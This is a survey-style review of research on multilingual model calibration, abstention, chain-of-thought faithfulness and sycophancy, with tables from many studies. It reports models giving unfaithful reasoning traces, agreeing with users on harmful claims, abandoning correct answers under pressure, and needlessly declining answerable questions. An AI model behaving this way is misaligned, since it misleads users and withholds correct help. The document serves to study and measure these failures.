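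Using the best single earlier layer raised LLaMA3's average AUROC from 64 to 71 percent. That layer therefore contains information about correctness that the output probabilities obscure. Aya's average AUROC fell slightly, from 68 to 67 percent, so its earlier layers may be better calibrated mainly because they assign less extreme probabilities, which improves calibration in any overconfident model.

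The improvement was large on MMMLU. Zhou and colleagues' main method, LACE, averages the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer, choosing them separately for each language. Isotonic regression, a standard correction, fits a curve from a model's confidence to its observed accuracy.

| ECE on MMMLU (%) | LLaMA3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4 | 24.4 |
| Final layer, with isotonic regression | 20.2 | 9.2 |
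| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| Average of good layers for all languages | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| LACE, with isotonic regression | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The standard correction helped Aya much more than LLaMA3. Aya is overconfident in every language, so one correction curve works for all of them, whereas LLaMA3's errors vary by language. With LACE, each language gets its own curve, so part of the final improvement may come from that rather than from the choice of layers.

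LACE lowered LLaMA3's ECE outside English from 38 to 19 percent on maths problems, but only from 26 to 21 percent on open questions. In both cases, it slightly raised ECE in English. It also needs a set of questions with known answers in each language, and low-resource languages have few of these.

### Stated confidence in translations

Two confidence measures can be equally well calibrated and still flag different answers as doubtful. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compares two such measures word by word in translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B produced the translations, and human annotators had marked the errors.

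The researchers asked each model for its confidence in five ways: listing the doubtful passages, giving each word a number from 0 to 1, giving each word one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain", and giving numbers or labels to each token instead. They compared these with token probability and entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

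| Average ECE (%) | Aya 23 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 6 | 5 |
| Token probability | 15 | 10 |
| Label for each word | 12 | 9 |
| Number for each word | 26 | 24 |
| List of doubtful passages | 31 | 33 |

Labels worked better than numbers. Numbers can be more precise, but both models gave only multiples of 0.1, and nearly all of Aya's word scores were multiples of 0.2.

Stated confidence had almost no relation to the internal measures. The highest average correlation was 0.17, and some were slightly negative. Every method was poor at detecting errors, with average F1 scores of 10 to 17 out of 100. Some methods had a low expected calibration error (ECE), but this is weak evidence that they can detect errors. Only about one token in twenty was wrong, so a constant confidence of 95 percent would also give an ECE close to zero.

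These results don't show that the models misreport their uncertainty, since token probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording. Marashian and colleagues also asked for confidence in a separate prompt that didn't say the translation was the model's own, so the replies are closer to a review of someone else's text.

### When software acts on confidence

Some systems send every question to a small model first and pass it to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low. If confidence is not comparable across languages, these systems will allocate the larger model unevenly. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated such systems in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu using small and large versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely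 options.

Giving the larger model the half of the questions on which the small models were least confident, rather than a random half, raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading questions and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts by topic. On a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, only Llama gained, by about 1 point. On that test, 63 to 86 percent of the small models' answers were wrong even among the fifth with the highest confidence.

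The larger model handled an average of 44 percent of the English questions and 53 percent of the Bangla ones. In one setting, the rates for two languages differed by 30 percentage points. Giving every language the same quota raised average accuracy in English from 61.1 to 62.5 percent and lowered it in the other three by 0.3 to 0.6 points, so overall accuracy barely changed. Hossen and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for low-resource languages, because the pattern varied with the model and task.

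### How readers take expressions of certainty

People also act on how confident a model seems, which they usually judge from its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable (2024)* reported that language models sound overconfident in English and that users rely heavily on them. It traced the overconfidence to post-training, in which human raters favoured answers without expressions of uncertainty. All the participants lived in the United States, though, and conventions for expressing doubt differ between languages.

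*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 parallel exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models seldom state their confidence unless asked, so the prompts included examples with phrases such as "I think" and "I'm sure". Speakers of each language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on these ratings labelled the Llama answers.

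GPT-4o largely followed each language's conventions for expressing confidence. It used strong expressions of certainty in 42 percent of its answers in English, 53 percent in German and 80 percent in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59 percent of its answers contained a weak expression such as "I think". Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11 percent of the time in English and 15 to 18 percent of the time in the other languages.

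For the reader study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, all with advanced proficiency. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. The researchers multiplied the share who relied on strongly worded answers by the share of such answers that were wrong, and called the product overreliance risk.

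| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers rely on a strongly worded answer (%) | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Strongly worded answer is wrong (%) | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Overreliance risk (%) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |

The risk was highest in Japanese, about 1.6 times that in English. The exact ratio is uncertain because the English figure pools all three groups of bilinguals, who may differ in how readily they trust an AI. The calculation also combines error rates on exam questions with readers' choices on geography questions.

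The comparison within the Japanese group is more informative, because the same people were more willing to rely on an answer when it was in Japanese, whether it expressed weak or strong confidence. Japanese speakers hedge so often that "I think" may signal little doubt. A model that uses more hedges in Japanese, as GPT-4o does, therefore doesn't necessarily protect its readers better. Developers who translate English expressions of uncertainty word for word could lead Japanese users to trust the answers too much. The study covers only languages with plenty of text, and readers of other languages may respond differently.

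### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a passage called a chain of thought or thinking trace. The trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful trace misleads readers about that process even if every step in it is correct.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied Qwen3 and several Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The models often reasoned in English even when told to think in the user's language. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote only 1 percent of its reasoning in Bengali when told to use it. Inserting a short phrase in the target language at the start of the reasoning made the models comply much more often, and raised this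 model's Bengali share to 91 percent. Answers often became less accurate as a result, especially in Yoruba, but this model's accuracy in Bengali rose from 51 to 62 percent.

To test consistency, researchers swapped reasoning traces between languages on school maths problems, using the 14-billion-parameter R1 model based on Qwen. Given Telugu traces, the model solved 40 percent of the Chinese problems. Given Chinese traces, it solved 87 percent of the Telugu problems, compared with less than 30 percent when it reasoned in Telugu. Weak reasoning in Telugu seems to explain more of the gap than poor understanding of the question. However, a Chinese trace usually contains the answer, so the model may only have had to copy it.

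Accuracy also depended on the languages of the problem and the trace. It was 33 percent for English problems with Swahili traces and 26 percent for Swahili problems with the same traces. Translating Swahili or Telugu traces into English usually made them more useful to the model.

To test faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues changed the trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. They removed the first, middle or last third in one test and altered a number in the final sentence in another. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model may have reached it without using that part of the trace. The table shows how often the models' answers repeated the altered number.

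| Answers with the planted number (%) | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 7B | 56 | 57 | 71 | 59 | 53 | 51 |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 62 | 59 | 28 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 12 | 43 | 59 | 61 | 60 | 40 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 52 | 48 | 63 | 44 | 33 | 38 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 24 | 26 | 7 | 56 | 53 | 49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their reasoning traces more in languages other than English. The difference is clearest in the two larger R1-Qwen models. The smaller models copied the planted number about as often in English as in German, and the largest Llama model copied it least in Chinese.

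Removing the last third of the trace usually reduced the R1 models' accuracy less than planting an error did. In German, R1-Qwen 32B lost 35 percent of its accuracy when that part was missing and 65 percent when the final number was wrong. English was an exception, with losses of 27 and 16 percent.

Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, rarely copying the planted number but losing 72 to 89 percent of its accuracy without the last third of its trace. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the maths problems were in its training data and that it had memorised the answers. Memorisation alone can't explain the results, since a model that had memorised the answers would hardly need the end of its trace. Qwen3 may instead have detected that the planted number contradicted the earlier steps.

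That possibility makes the English results hard to interpret too. Zhao and colleagues treat a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of greater faithfulness, but a model that follows its reasoning closely could also spot the error and correct it. R1-Qwen 32B may copy fewer planted numbers in English because it relies less on its written reasoning there, or because it is better at checking that reasoning.

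## Saying "I don't know" in different languages

A model that can detect when its answer is doubtful can decline to give it. It can err by guessing when it lacks the answer or by declining a question it could have answered. A test that counts only wrong guesses will make a model look honest in any language where it often declines to answer.

### Scoring the decision to abstain

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, count both mistakes. They have the model propose an answer to every question, and then let it decide whether to give that answer or abstain. There are four possible outcomes:

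| | Model abstains | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed answer is wrong | Good decision (TP) | Bad decision (FN) |
| Proposed answer is right | Bad decision (FP) | Good decision (TN) |

Abstain accuracy is the share of good decisions:

$$\text{abstain accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}$$

The main tests were machine translations of two English multiple-choice sets, M-MMLU (exam questions) and M-HellaSwag (common sense), with about 800 test questions per language. Feng and colleagues compared eight high-resource languages other than English, including German, Chinese and Vietnamese, with seven low-resource languages of South Asia, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali.

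Methods that researchers developed in English did much worse in the low-resource languages. Cohere's Aya 101 had its largest drop on M-HellaSwag, from 61.5 to 41.0 percent, when it had to decide whether it needed more information. GPT-4's score with a method based on instruction tuning fell even further on the same test, from 65.6 to 33.0 percent. Asking Aya for its confidence worked fairly well on M-MMLU in the high-resource languages (61.3 percent) but not in the low-resource ones (48.6 percent), where the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

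### Feedback in related languages

In Feng and colleagues' own method, the model first proposes an answer. It then writes three paragraphs of feedback on whether that answer is correct, each in a different language related to the question's language. Finally, it reads the question, the answer and the feedback, and abstains if it judges the answer false.

The researchers found related languages using a database that describes each language's grammar, sounds, ancestry and location. They also tried feedback in the question's language, in English and in randomly chosen languages.

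| Abstain accuracy on M-MMLU (%) | Aya, high-resource | Aya, low-resource | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 61.3 | 48.6 | 43.2 | 48.7 |
| Feedback in the question's language | 51.2 | 55.1 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| Feedback in English | 61.1 | 59.9 | 78.9 | 61.7 |
| Feedback in random languages | 54.0 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| Feedback in related languages | 63.1 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 67.8 |

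Using related languages gave the best average in the low-resource group for both models on both tests. Feng and colleagues report a gain of up to 9.2 percent over the best earlier method. This appears to be a relative gain, since it matches GPT-4's rise from 62.1 to 67.8 percent on M-MMLU, a difference of 5.7 points. On M-HellaSwag, both models gained less than 2 points. Across repeated runs, the method's score in low-resource languages had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the smaller gains are less certain.

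Disagreement seems to make the feedback useful. Three paragraphs of feedback in one language mostly repeated each other, while feedback in related languages conflicted more often, and the model decided best when the feedback conflicted. Cultural closeness may matter more than linguistic closeness. When the researchers chose languages from the same cultural group in the World Values Survey, average abstain accuracy in low-resource languages was 53.2 percent, compared with 44.3 percent for the standard choice.

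Having Aya, a more multilingual model, write the feedback on GPT-4's answers also raised abstain accuracy in the low-resource languages from 67.8 to 71.5 percent, but lowered it in the high-resource ones.

Later work uses other signs that a model doesn't know an answer. MKA, a method covered in the section on comparing answers, checks whether a model's answers in several languages agree. Other researchers have trained probes on a model's activations to detect whether a question is beyond the model's knowledge.

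### When declining everything scores well

Abstain accuracy can make weak models look good. Feng and colleagues also report a measure called effective reliability, the share of questions the model answers correctly minus the share it answers wrongly. Questions on which it abstains count as zero. If $W$ is the share of all questions for which the proposed answer is wrong, the two measures are related by

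$$\text{abstain accuracy} = \text{effective reliability} + W$$

This holds because the model either gives or withholds each wrong answer, so the share it withholds is $W$ minus the share it gives. Abstain accuracy is the withheld share plus the share of correct answers the model gives.

For Aya with feedback in related languages, the figures on M-MMLU are:

| | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
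| Abstain accuracy (%) | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| Effective reliability (points) | 2.8 | −2.9 |
| Proposed answers that are wrong (%, calculated) | 60.3 | 66.4 |

Aya's abstain accuracy is about the same in both groups, but in the low-resource languages it gave more wrong answers than right ones. If it had declined every question in those languages, its abstain accuracy would have been 66.4 percent, higher than with any method compared. Its effective reliability would also have improved, to zero.

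A model that never abstains also distorts comparisons, because its abstain accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. Part of the drop in GPT-4's abstain accuracy, from 78.5 percent in high-resource languages to 67.8 percent in low-resource ones, may therefore come from getting fewer answers right rather than from being worse at recognizing when to abstain.

Feng and colleagues found that models more often answered wrongly in high-resource languages and more often abstained needlessly in low-resource ones, declining questions they would have answered correctly. They consider the extra caution desirable because models are less accurate in low-resource languages. Lower accuracy is a good reason to abstain more often overall, but each needless abstention still deprives users of a correct answer.

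### The same question, different decisions

If a model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge once for all languages, it should usually make the same decision about whether to answer a question or say "I don't know" when the question is translated, at least if its answers are equally good in each language. Feng and colleagues compared these decisions in groups of three languages and found more overlap among related languages than among unrelated ones, and more among high-resource languages than among low-resource ones.

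Full agreement was rare, however. The model abstained in all three languages or in none of them on 23.1 percent of questions for the related group, 20.9 percent for the unrelated group, 32.1 percent for the high-resource group and 16.2 percent for the low-resource group. If the model had abstained at random half the time in each language, all three would have agreed on about 25 percent of questions.

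Random variation is unlikely to explain this. When the researchers sampled new feedback three times for the same M-MMLU questions in six low-resource languages, the model made the same decision all three times on 71 to 84 percent of them.

Feng and colleagues conclude that abstaining is a language-specific problem. Their results fit the hypothesis that a model's behaviour in one language doesn't carry over to others, but two other causes could contribute. A model that knows the answer in only one language should answer in that language and abstain in the others, and the method uses different feedback languages for each version of a question.

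### Low hallucination rates in Swahili and Yoruba

NoMIRACL, a dataset in 18 languages, shows most clearly how a model that often declines to answer can seem to have good judgement. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset to test models that answer from search results. Native speakers wrote questions, a search system found up to ten Wikipedia passages for each, and the speakers marked which passages contained the answer. For some questions, none of the passages contained it.

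The model sees the question and the passages, and must reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". The instructions and both replies are in English, whatever the language of the question. Two rates describe its mistakes:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{"Yes" replies}}{\text{questions with no answer in the passages}}$$

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{"I don't know" replies}}{\text{questions with an answer in the passages}}$$

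A model that can't distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones can still have a hallucination rate of 0 if it always replies "I don't know", but its error rate is then 100 percent. If it always replies "Yes", the two rates are reversed.

A simple measure of that ability is how much more often the model replies "Yes" when the answer is there than when it isn't. It equals 100 minus the sum of the two rates, so it is 0 for both of these models and 100 for a perfect one. The "Gap" columns in the table show this measure for two small open models.

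| | Llama 3 8B: hallucination (%) | Llama 3 8B: error (%) | Llama 3 8B: gap (calculated) | Mistral 7B: hallucination (%) | Mistral 7B: error (%) | Mistral 7B: gap (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.2 | 41.6 | 39.2 | 42.8 | 8.0 | 49.2 |
| Spanish | 30.0 | 26.8 | 43.2 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 54.8 |
| Chinese | 64.4 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 45.2 | 13.2 | 41.6 |
| Telugu | 13.2 | 65.6 | 21.2 | 74.0 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
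| Swahili | 4.0 | 80.8 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 57.6 | 27.6 |
| Yoruba | 1.6 | 91.7 | 6.7 | 23.6 | 50.0 | 26.4 |
| All 18 languages | 26.8 | 45.3 | 27.9 | 40.0 | 25.5 | 34.5 |

Llama 3 replied "I don't know" to 98.4 percent of the Yoruba questions without an answer and to 91.7 percent of those with one. This gave Yoruba the lowest hallucination rate of Llama 3's languages, but made the replies nearly useless. Mistral also declined often in Swahili and Yoruba, but in Telugu it usually replied that there was an answer, whether or not there was one. Both models were worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones in these three languages than in English, but they didn't always err by declining too often.

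Thakur and colleagues suggest a different reason for the low hallucination rates in Swahili and Yoruba. Both languages have small Wikipedias, so when the answer is missing, the search may return irrelevant passages that are easy to reject. But this doesn't explain why Llama 3 missed 91.7 percent of the answers that were in the passages, because the right passage should be easier to find among irrelevant ones.

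Some of those errors may come from the test setup. To save money, the researchers cut each passage to its first 375 tokens, which leaves less text when the tokenizer splits words into many pieces. If the cut removed the answer, "I don't know" would be the right reply.

### Changing the habit without improving the judgement

How often a model declines to answer can change a lot while its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones stays about the same. Thakur and colleagues tried three other prompts with Mistral. Repeating the instructions after the passages raised its average hallucination rate from 40 to 56 percent and cut its error rate from 25.5 to 10 percent. Asking for a step-by-step explanation lowered its hallucination rate to 30 percent and raised its error rate to 34 percent. With all four prompts, Mistral declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable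 ones, by 32 to 36 percentage points.

Training on NoMIRACL's own examples affected Llama 3 differently in each language, although the training data covered all 18. In Arabic, its hallucination rate rose from 19.6 to 83 percent and its error rate fell from 53.6 to 6 percent. In Telugu, its hallucination rate fell to zero and its error rate rose to 87.5 percent. The average gap fell from about 28 to 21 points for Llama 3 and from about 35 to 10 for Mistral. Thakur and colleagues call the results unstable, and other training settings might have worked better, but including a language in the training data didn't guarantee better judgement in it.

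Honesty training in general is also known to make models decline too often. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, reports that training on examples of abstention can make models decline questions they could answer. Training on preferences, which can reward correct answers as well as appropriate abstentions, sometimes reduces the problem. The studies reviewed have mixed findings on whether abstention learned on one task carries over to others, so assuming that it carries over to other languages would be risky.

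### Anthropic's net score

In its own tests, Anthropic calls effective reliability the "net score", which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones (*System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026). The model answers without web search, and each answer counts as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

For languages other than English, Anthropic used ECLeKTic, the Google dataset of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Anthropic kept only the questions in the language of their source article. A question from a German article appears only in German, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can recall the fact in Hindi. The test is also a poor way to compare languages, because each language has different questions.

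Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before answering, got the highest net score of the Claude models compared. Setting it to think harder gave more correct answers but a slightly lower net score, so wrong answers must have increased even more.

Models with the same net score can differ greatly in how often they guess. Here are two invented models that each face 100 questions:

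| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 10 |
| Net score | 30 | 30 |
| Correct answers, as a share of answers given | 80% | 67% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 10 | −30 |

The guessing model answers 40 more questions than the cautious one, getting 20 more right and 20 more wrong. These cancel out in the net score. The extra correct answers may be worth the mistakes to someone settling a pub quiz argument, but probably not to someone checking the dose of a medicine.

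In general, if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points, answering with a probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile when

$$p - \lambda(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The net score sets $\lambda = 1$, so it rewards answering whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. With $\lambda = 3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. A single model could also behave like the cautious model in English and the guessing model in Yoruba, yet get the same net score in both.

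Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar pattern. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

### Mythos Preview and later results

Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from 2026, on obscure factual questions in English and other languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, reports that on ECLeKTic the model answered 12.1 percent of questions incorrectly, the lowest rate in the comparison, and was unsure on 55.2 percent. If it got the remaining 32.7 percent right, its net score (correct minus incorrect) was 20.6, and about 73 percent of the answers it gave were correct.

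The figures don't establish that this is well calibrated, as the summary describes it, because Llama 3 also had a low rate of wrong answers and frequently declined to answer in Yoruba. Mythos Preview did much better than Llama 3 on the questions it attempted, but it's unclear how many of the others it could have answered.

In Goldman and colleagues' test, the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 57 percent of the ECLeKTic questions correctly in their source language. If the questions and grading were the same, Mythos Preview must have declined to answer many questions it could have answered correctly, unless it had learned fewer of these facts than the older model. Different instructions, questions or grading could also explain Mythos Preview's lower score.

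The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on multilingual factual honesty, though Anthropic may still include this test in its general evaluation of factual hallucinations. The card's multilingual performance section covers two sets of exam questions, GMMLU and MILU, but accuracy on such exams doesn't show whether a model admits what it doesn't know.

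## Agreeing with the user in thirty-eight languages

A model that answers correctly may still drop its answer when the user objects, or praise a plan it would otherwise criticise. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure this sycophancy, and pointed out that current research does not test how people perceive the replies. The choice of measure can reverse the result of a comparison between languages. A study of 38 languages found more agreement with the user in languages with little available text. A smaller study counted only the correct answers that a model gave up, and found that one model did so most often in English.

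### Choosing between two fixed replies

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. In each prompt, a user states an opinion and asks the model to agree. One user, for example, has started eating only meat and asks whether plants aren't mostly toxic to humans anyway. The researchers used 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, which makes 4,950 prompts per language and 1,128,600 across all 38 languages and six models.

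The model writes nothing in this test. Each prompt comes with two fixed replies, one that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses, and the researchers calculate which of them the model considers more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens, the score is the average log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of the confidence measure that Xue and colleagues used:

$$S(x, y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{N}$$

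Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole reply. The model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply has the higher score. Here is an invented example with two very short replies:

| Reply | Token probabilities | Probability of the whole reply | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.020 | −0.98 |
| Disagreeing | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.015 | −0.84 |

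The disagreeing reply has the higher score, so the model is not sycophantic here, although the agreeing reply is more probable as a whole.

Shah and colleagues chose this method because a reader may not be able to tell whether a free-form answer agrees with the user when it is in a language the model writes badly.

### Rates in three groups of languages

The study covers 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource ones such as Hindi and Tamil, and five that are almost absent from the usual post-training data: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. Shah and colleagues call these five "zero-shot" languages.

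| Agreeing reply preferred (%) | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot | Gap, high-resource to zero-shot (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 | 13.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 18.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 | 29.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 | 36.4 |

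All six models preferred the agreeing reply more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. Mistral's rate was nearly twice as high in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones, while Gemma 3's was barely higher and Sarvam-M's was slightly lower. Sarvam-M specialises in Indian languages, and 11 of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian. It might have shown a much larger gap with other low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Yoruba.

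Four of the 33 topics are safety-critical: illegal activities, drug use, revenge and mental health treatment. The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about the same on these as on neutral topics such as diet and entertainment. For Qwen, it was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. For Mistral, it was 28.8 and 29.0. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on the topics where it matters most.

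Equal gaps between languages don't show that a model takes no extra care with dangerous topics. For example, a model could prefer the agreeing reply on 10 percent of dangerous prompts and 30 percent of neutral ones in Spanish, and on 30 and 50 percent in Lao. The gap is 20 points for both kinds of topic, but the model is more careful with the dangerous ones in both languages. The stronger evidence is that, in languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeing reply on more than 70 percent of safety-critical prompts.

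### What else the score could reflect

A model that understood neither the prompt nor the replies would choose between the replies at random and have a sycophancy rate of 50 percent. All six models are well below that rate in high-resource languages and closer to it in zero-shot ones, where they range from 35 to 57 percent. Much of the increase could therefore come from confusion rather than a tendency to agree. Confusion would also produce similar gaps on every topic. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which also compares prewritten sentences, has the same weakness.

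A model that is confused by a language may not agree exactly 50 percent of the time, because the fixed replies may favour agreement. In all three examples that Shah and colleagues print, the agreeing reply opens with "Yes" and repeats much of the user's wording. In one, the user praises strict authoritarian governments over messy democracies. The agreeing reply repeats both phrases, while the disagreeing reply uses mostly new words, such as "individual liberties". Language models tend to give higher probability to words that have already appeared in the text, and they can do this while understanding little of it. Repetition may therefore be one of the few patterns a model can still use in a language it reads badly.

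Shah and colleagues don't describe a baseline that would show how much this matters. Researchers could score the same two replies after a prompt that asks about the topic without stating an opinion, and subtract the resulting rate of agreement from the original one. Suppose a model prefers the agreeing reply in Lao 57 percent of the time when the user states an opinion and 54 percent when the user doesn't. Suppose the rates in English are 25 and 10 percent. The user's opinion would then add 3 points in Lao and 15 in English, so the model would be more sycophantic in English.

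Averaging over tokens adds another problem in languages with high fertility, where the tokenizer splits each word into many pieces. In this invented example, the two replies have the same total log-probability in both languages, but the Lao tokenizer splits the agreeing reply more finely than the disagreeing one:

| | Agreeing reply | Disagreeing reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability, both languages | −30 | −26 | |
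| English, 20 and 20 tokens | −1.50 | −1.30 | Disagreeing |
| Lao, 100 and 80 tokens | −0.30 | −0.325 | Agreeing |

The model's result changes from non-sycophantic to sycophantic only because of the token counts. If both replies grew in tokens by the same factor, their order would stay the same, and if the disagreeing reply grew more, the error would favour disagreement. But repeated wording could bias the result towards agreement. When a word from the prompt consists of ten tokens, the last nine are easy to predict once the model has started copying it, and each of them raises the average. Shah and colleagues say their score separates a model's preferences from its fluency, but it probably does so only in part.

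Translation quality may also differ between the groups. The researchers used three machine translation systems, each for a different set of languages. Two volunteers per language reviewed the translations and gave the same rating about 90 percent of the time, but this agreement rate doesn't show how many translations they approved.

### Tokenizer fertility as a predictor

Shah and colleagues propose that high fertility causes much of the sycophancy. When the tokenizer breaks a prompt into small pieces, they argue, the model represents its meaning poorly and agrees instead of refusing as it learned to in post-training. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with higher fertility had higher sycophancy rates. The link was weak in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the two models' tokenizers, which are suited to Indian scripts, and call the pattern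 causal evidence for their proposal.

The comparison can't support a causal claim, because the developers of these two models also gave them more training in the relevant languages. A cleaner test would compare Assamese with Bengali. The two languages share a script, so a tokenizer should split them similarly, but Shah and colleagues place Assamese in the zero-shot group and Bengali in the low-resource one. If a model were far more sycophantic in Assamese, the likely cause would be missing training data rather than the tokenizer.

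The study's fertility measure also has a problem, because it counts whatever stands between two spaces as a word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages, normally don't separate words with spaces, so a whole phrase can count as one word and fertility will look very high with any tokenizer. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have the same problem but belong to the high-resource group, so the error doesn't always favour the hypothesis. Counting tokens per translated sentence would avoid it.

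In a separate analysis, resource group alone explained 32 to 72 percent of the variation between languages, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised the range to 61 to 91 percent. Shah and colleagues take this increase as evidence that the structure of a language matters. But 13 of the 18 scripts in the study appear in only one language each, and a regression with a separate term for each script fits those languages perfectly whether or not script has any effect.

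### Literal and adapted prompts in Hindi

Direct translation may also miss the situations in which people expect agreement. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, compared English prompts with literal Hindi translations and with Hindi versions adapted to Indian culture. For each of the 50 prompts in each condition, the model had to choose between a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic reply.

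Four open models chose the sycophantic reply 12 to 16 percentage points more often with the adapted Hindi prompts than with the English ones. Sattigeri tested literal translations on only one of them, Qwen 2.5-Coder 7B, which was sycophantic on none of the English prompts, one of the literal translations and eight of the adapted prompts. The change of setting, rather than language, therefore accounts for most of the increase in this model. The gap between the adapted Hindi and English prompts was largest when users asked for advice, at 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Mistral.

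This is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues, who used direct translations and found a 16-point gap between high- and low-resource languages in the closely related Qwen 2.5 7B. Hindi may be an easy case among the low-resource languages, or scoring fixed replies may have widened the gap. Sattigeri's study is too small to decide between these explanations. Adapting a prompt also changes the question, and some of the adapted questions may have been harder.

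### Correct answers abandoned under pressure

Neither study measured whether the model could answer correctly on its own. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) had each model answer multiple-choice questions and then objected to its answer. They used 100 questions from TruthfulQA and 100 exam questions, each in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.

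They objected in four ways, always in the language of the question. They told the model that it was wrong and should reconsider, claimed that most people disagreed, expressed doubt, or said that a new answer would mean a lot to them. None of the objections suggested another answer. The researchers call a changed answer "true sycophancy" if the first answer was correct and "uninformed deference" if it was wrong.

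| Correct answers changed under pressure (%) | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 51 | 46 | 47 | 53 | 48 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 68 | 69 | 61 | 73 | 61 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 64 | 30 | 46 | 39 | 22 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exams | 63 | 40 | 51 | 44 | 32 | 25 |
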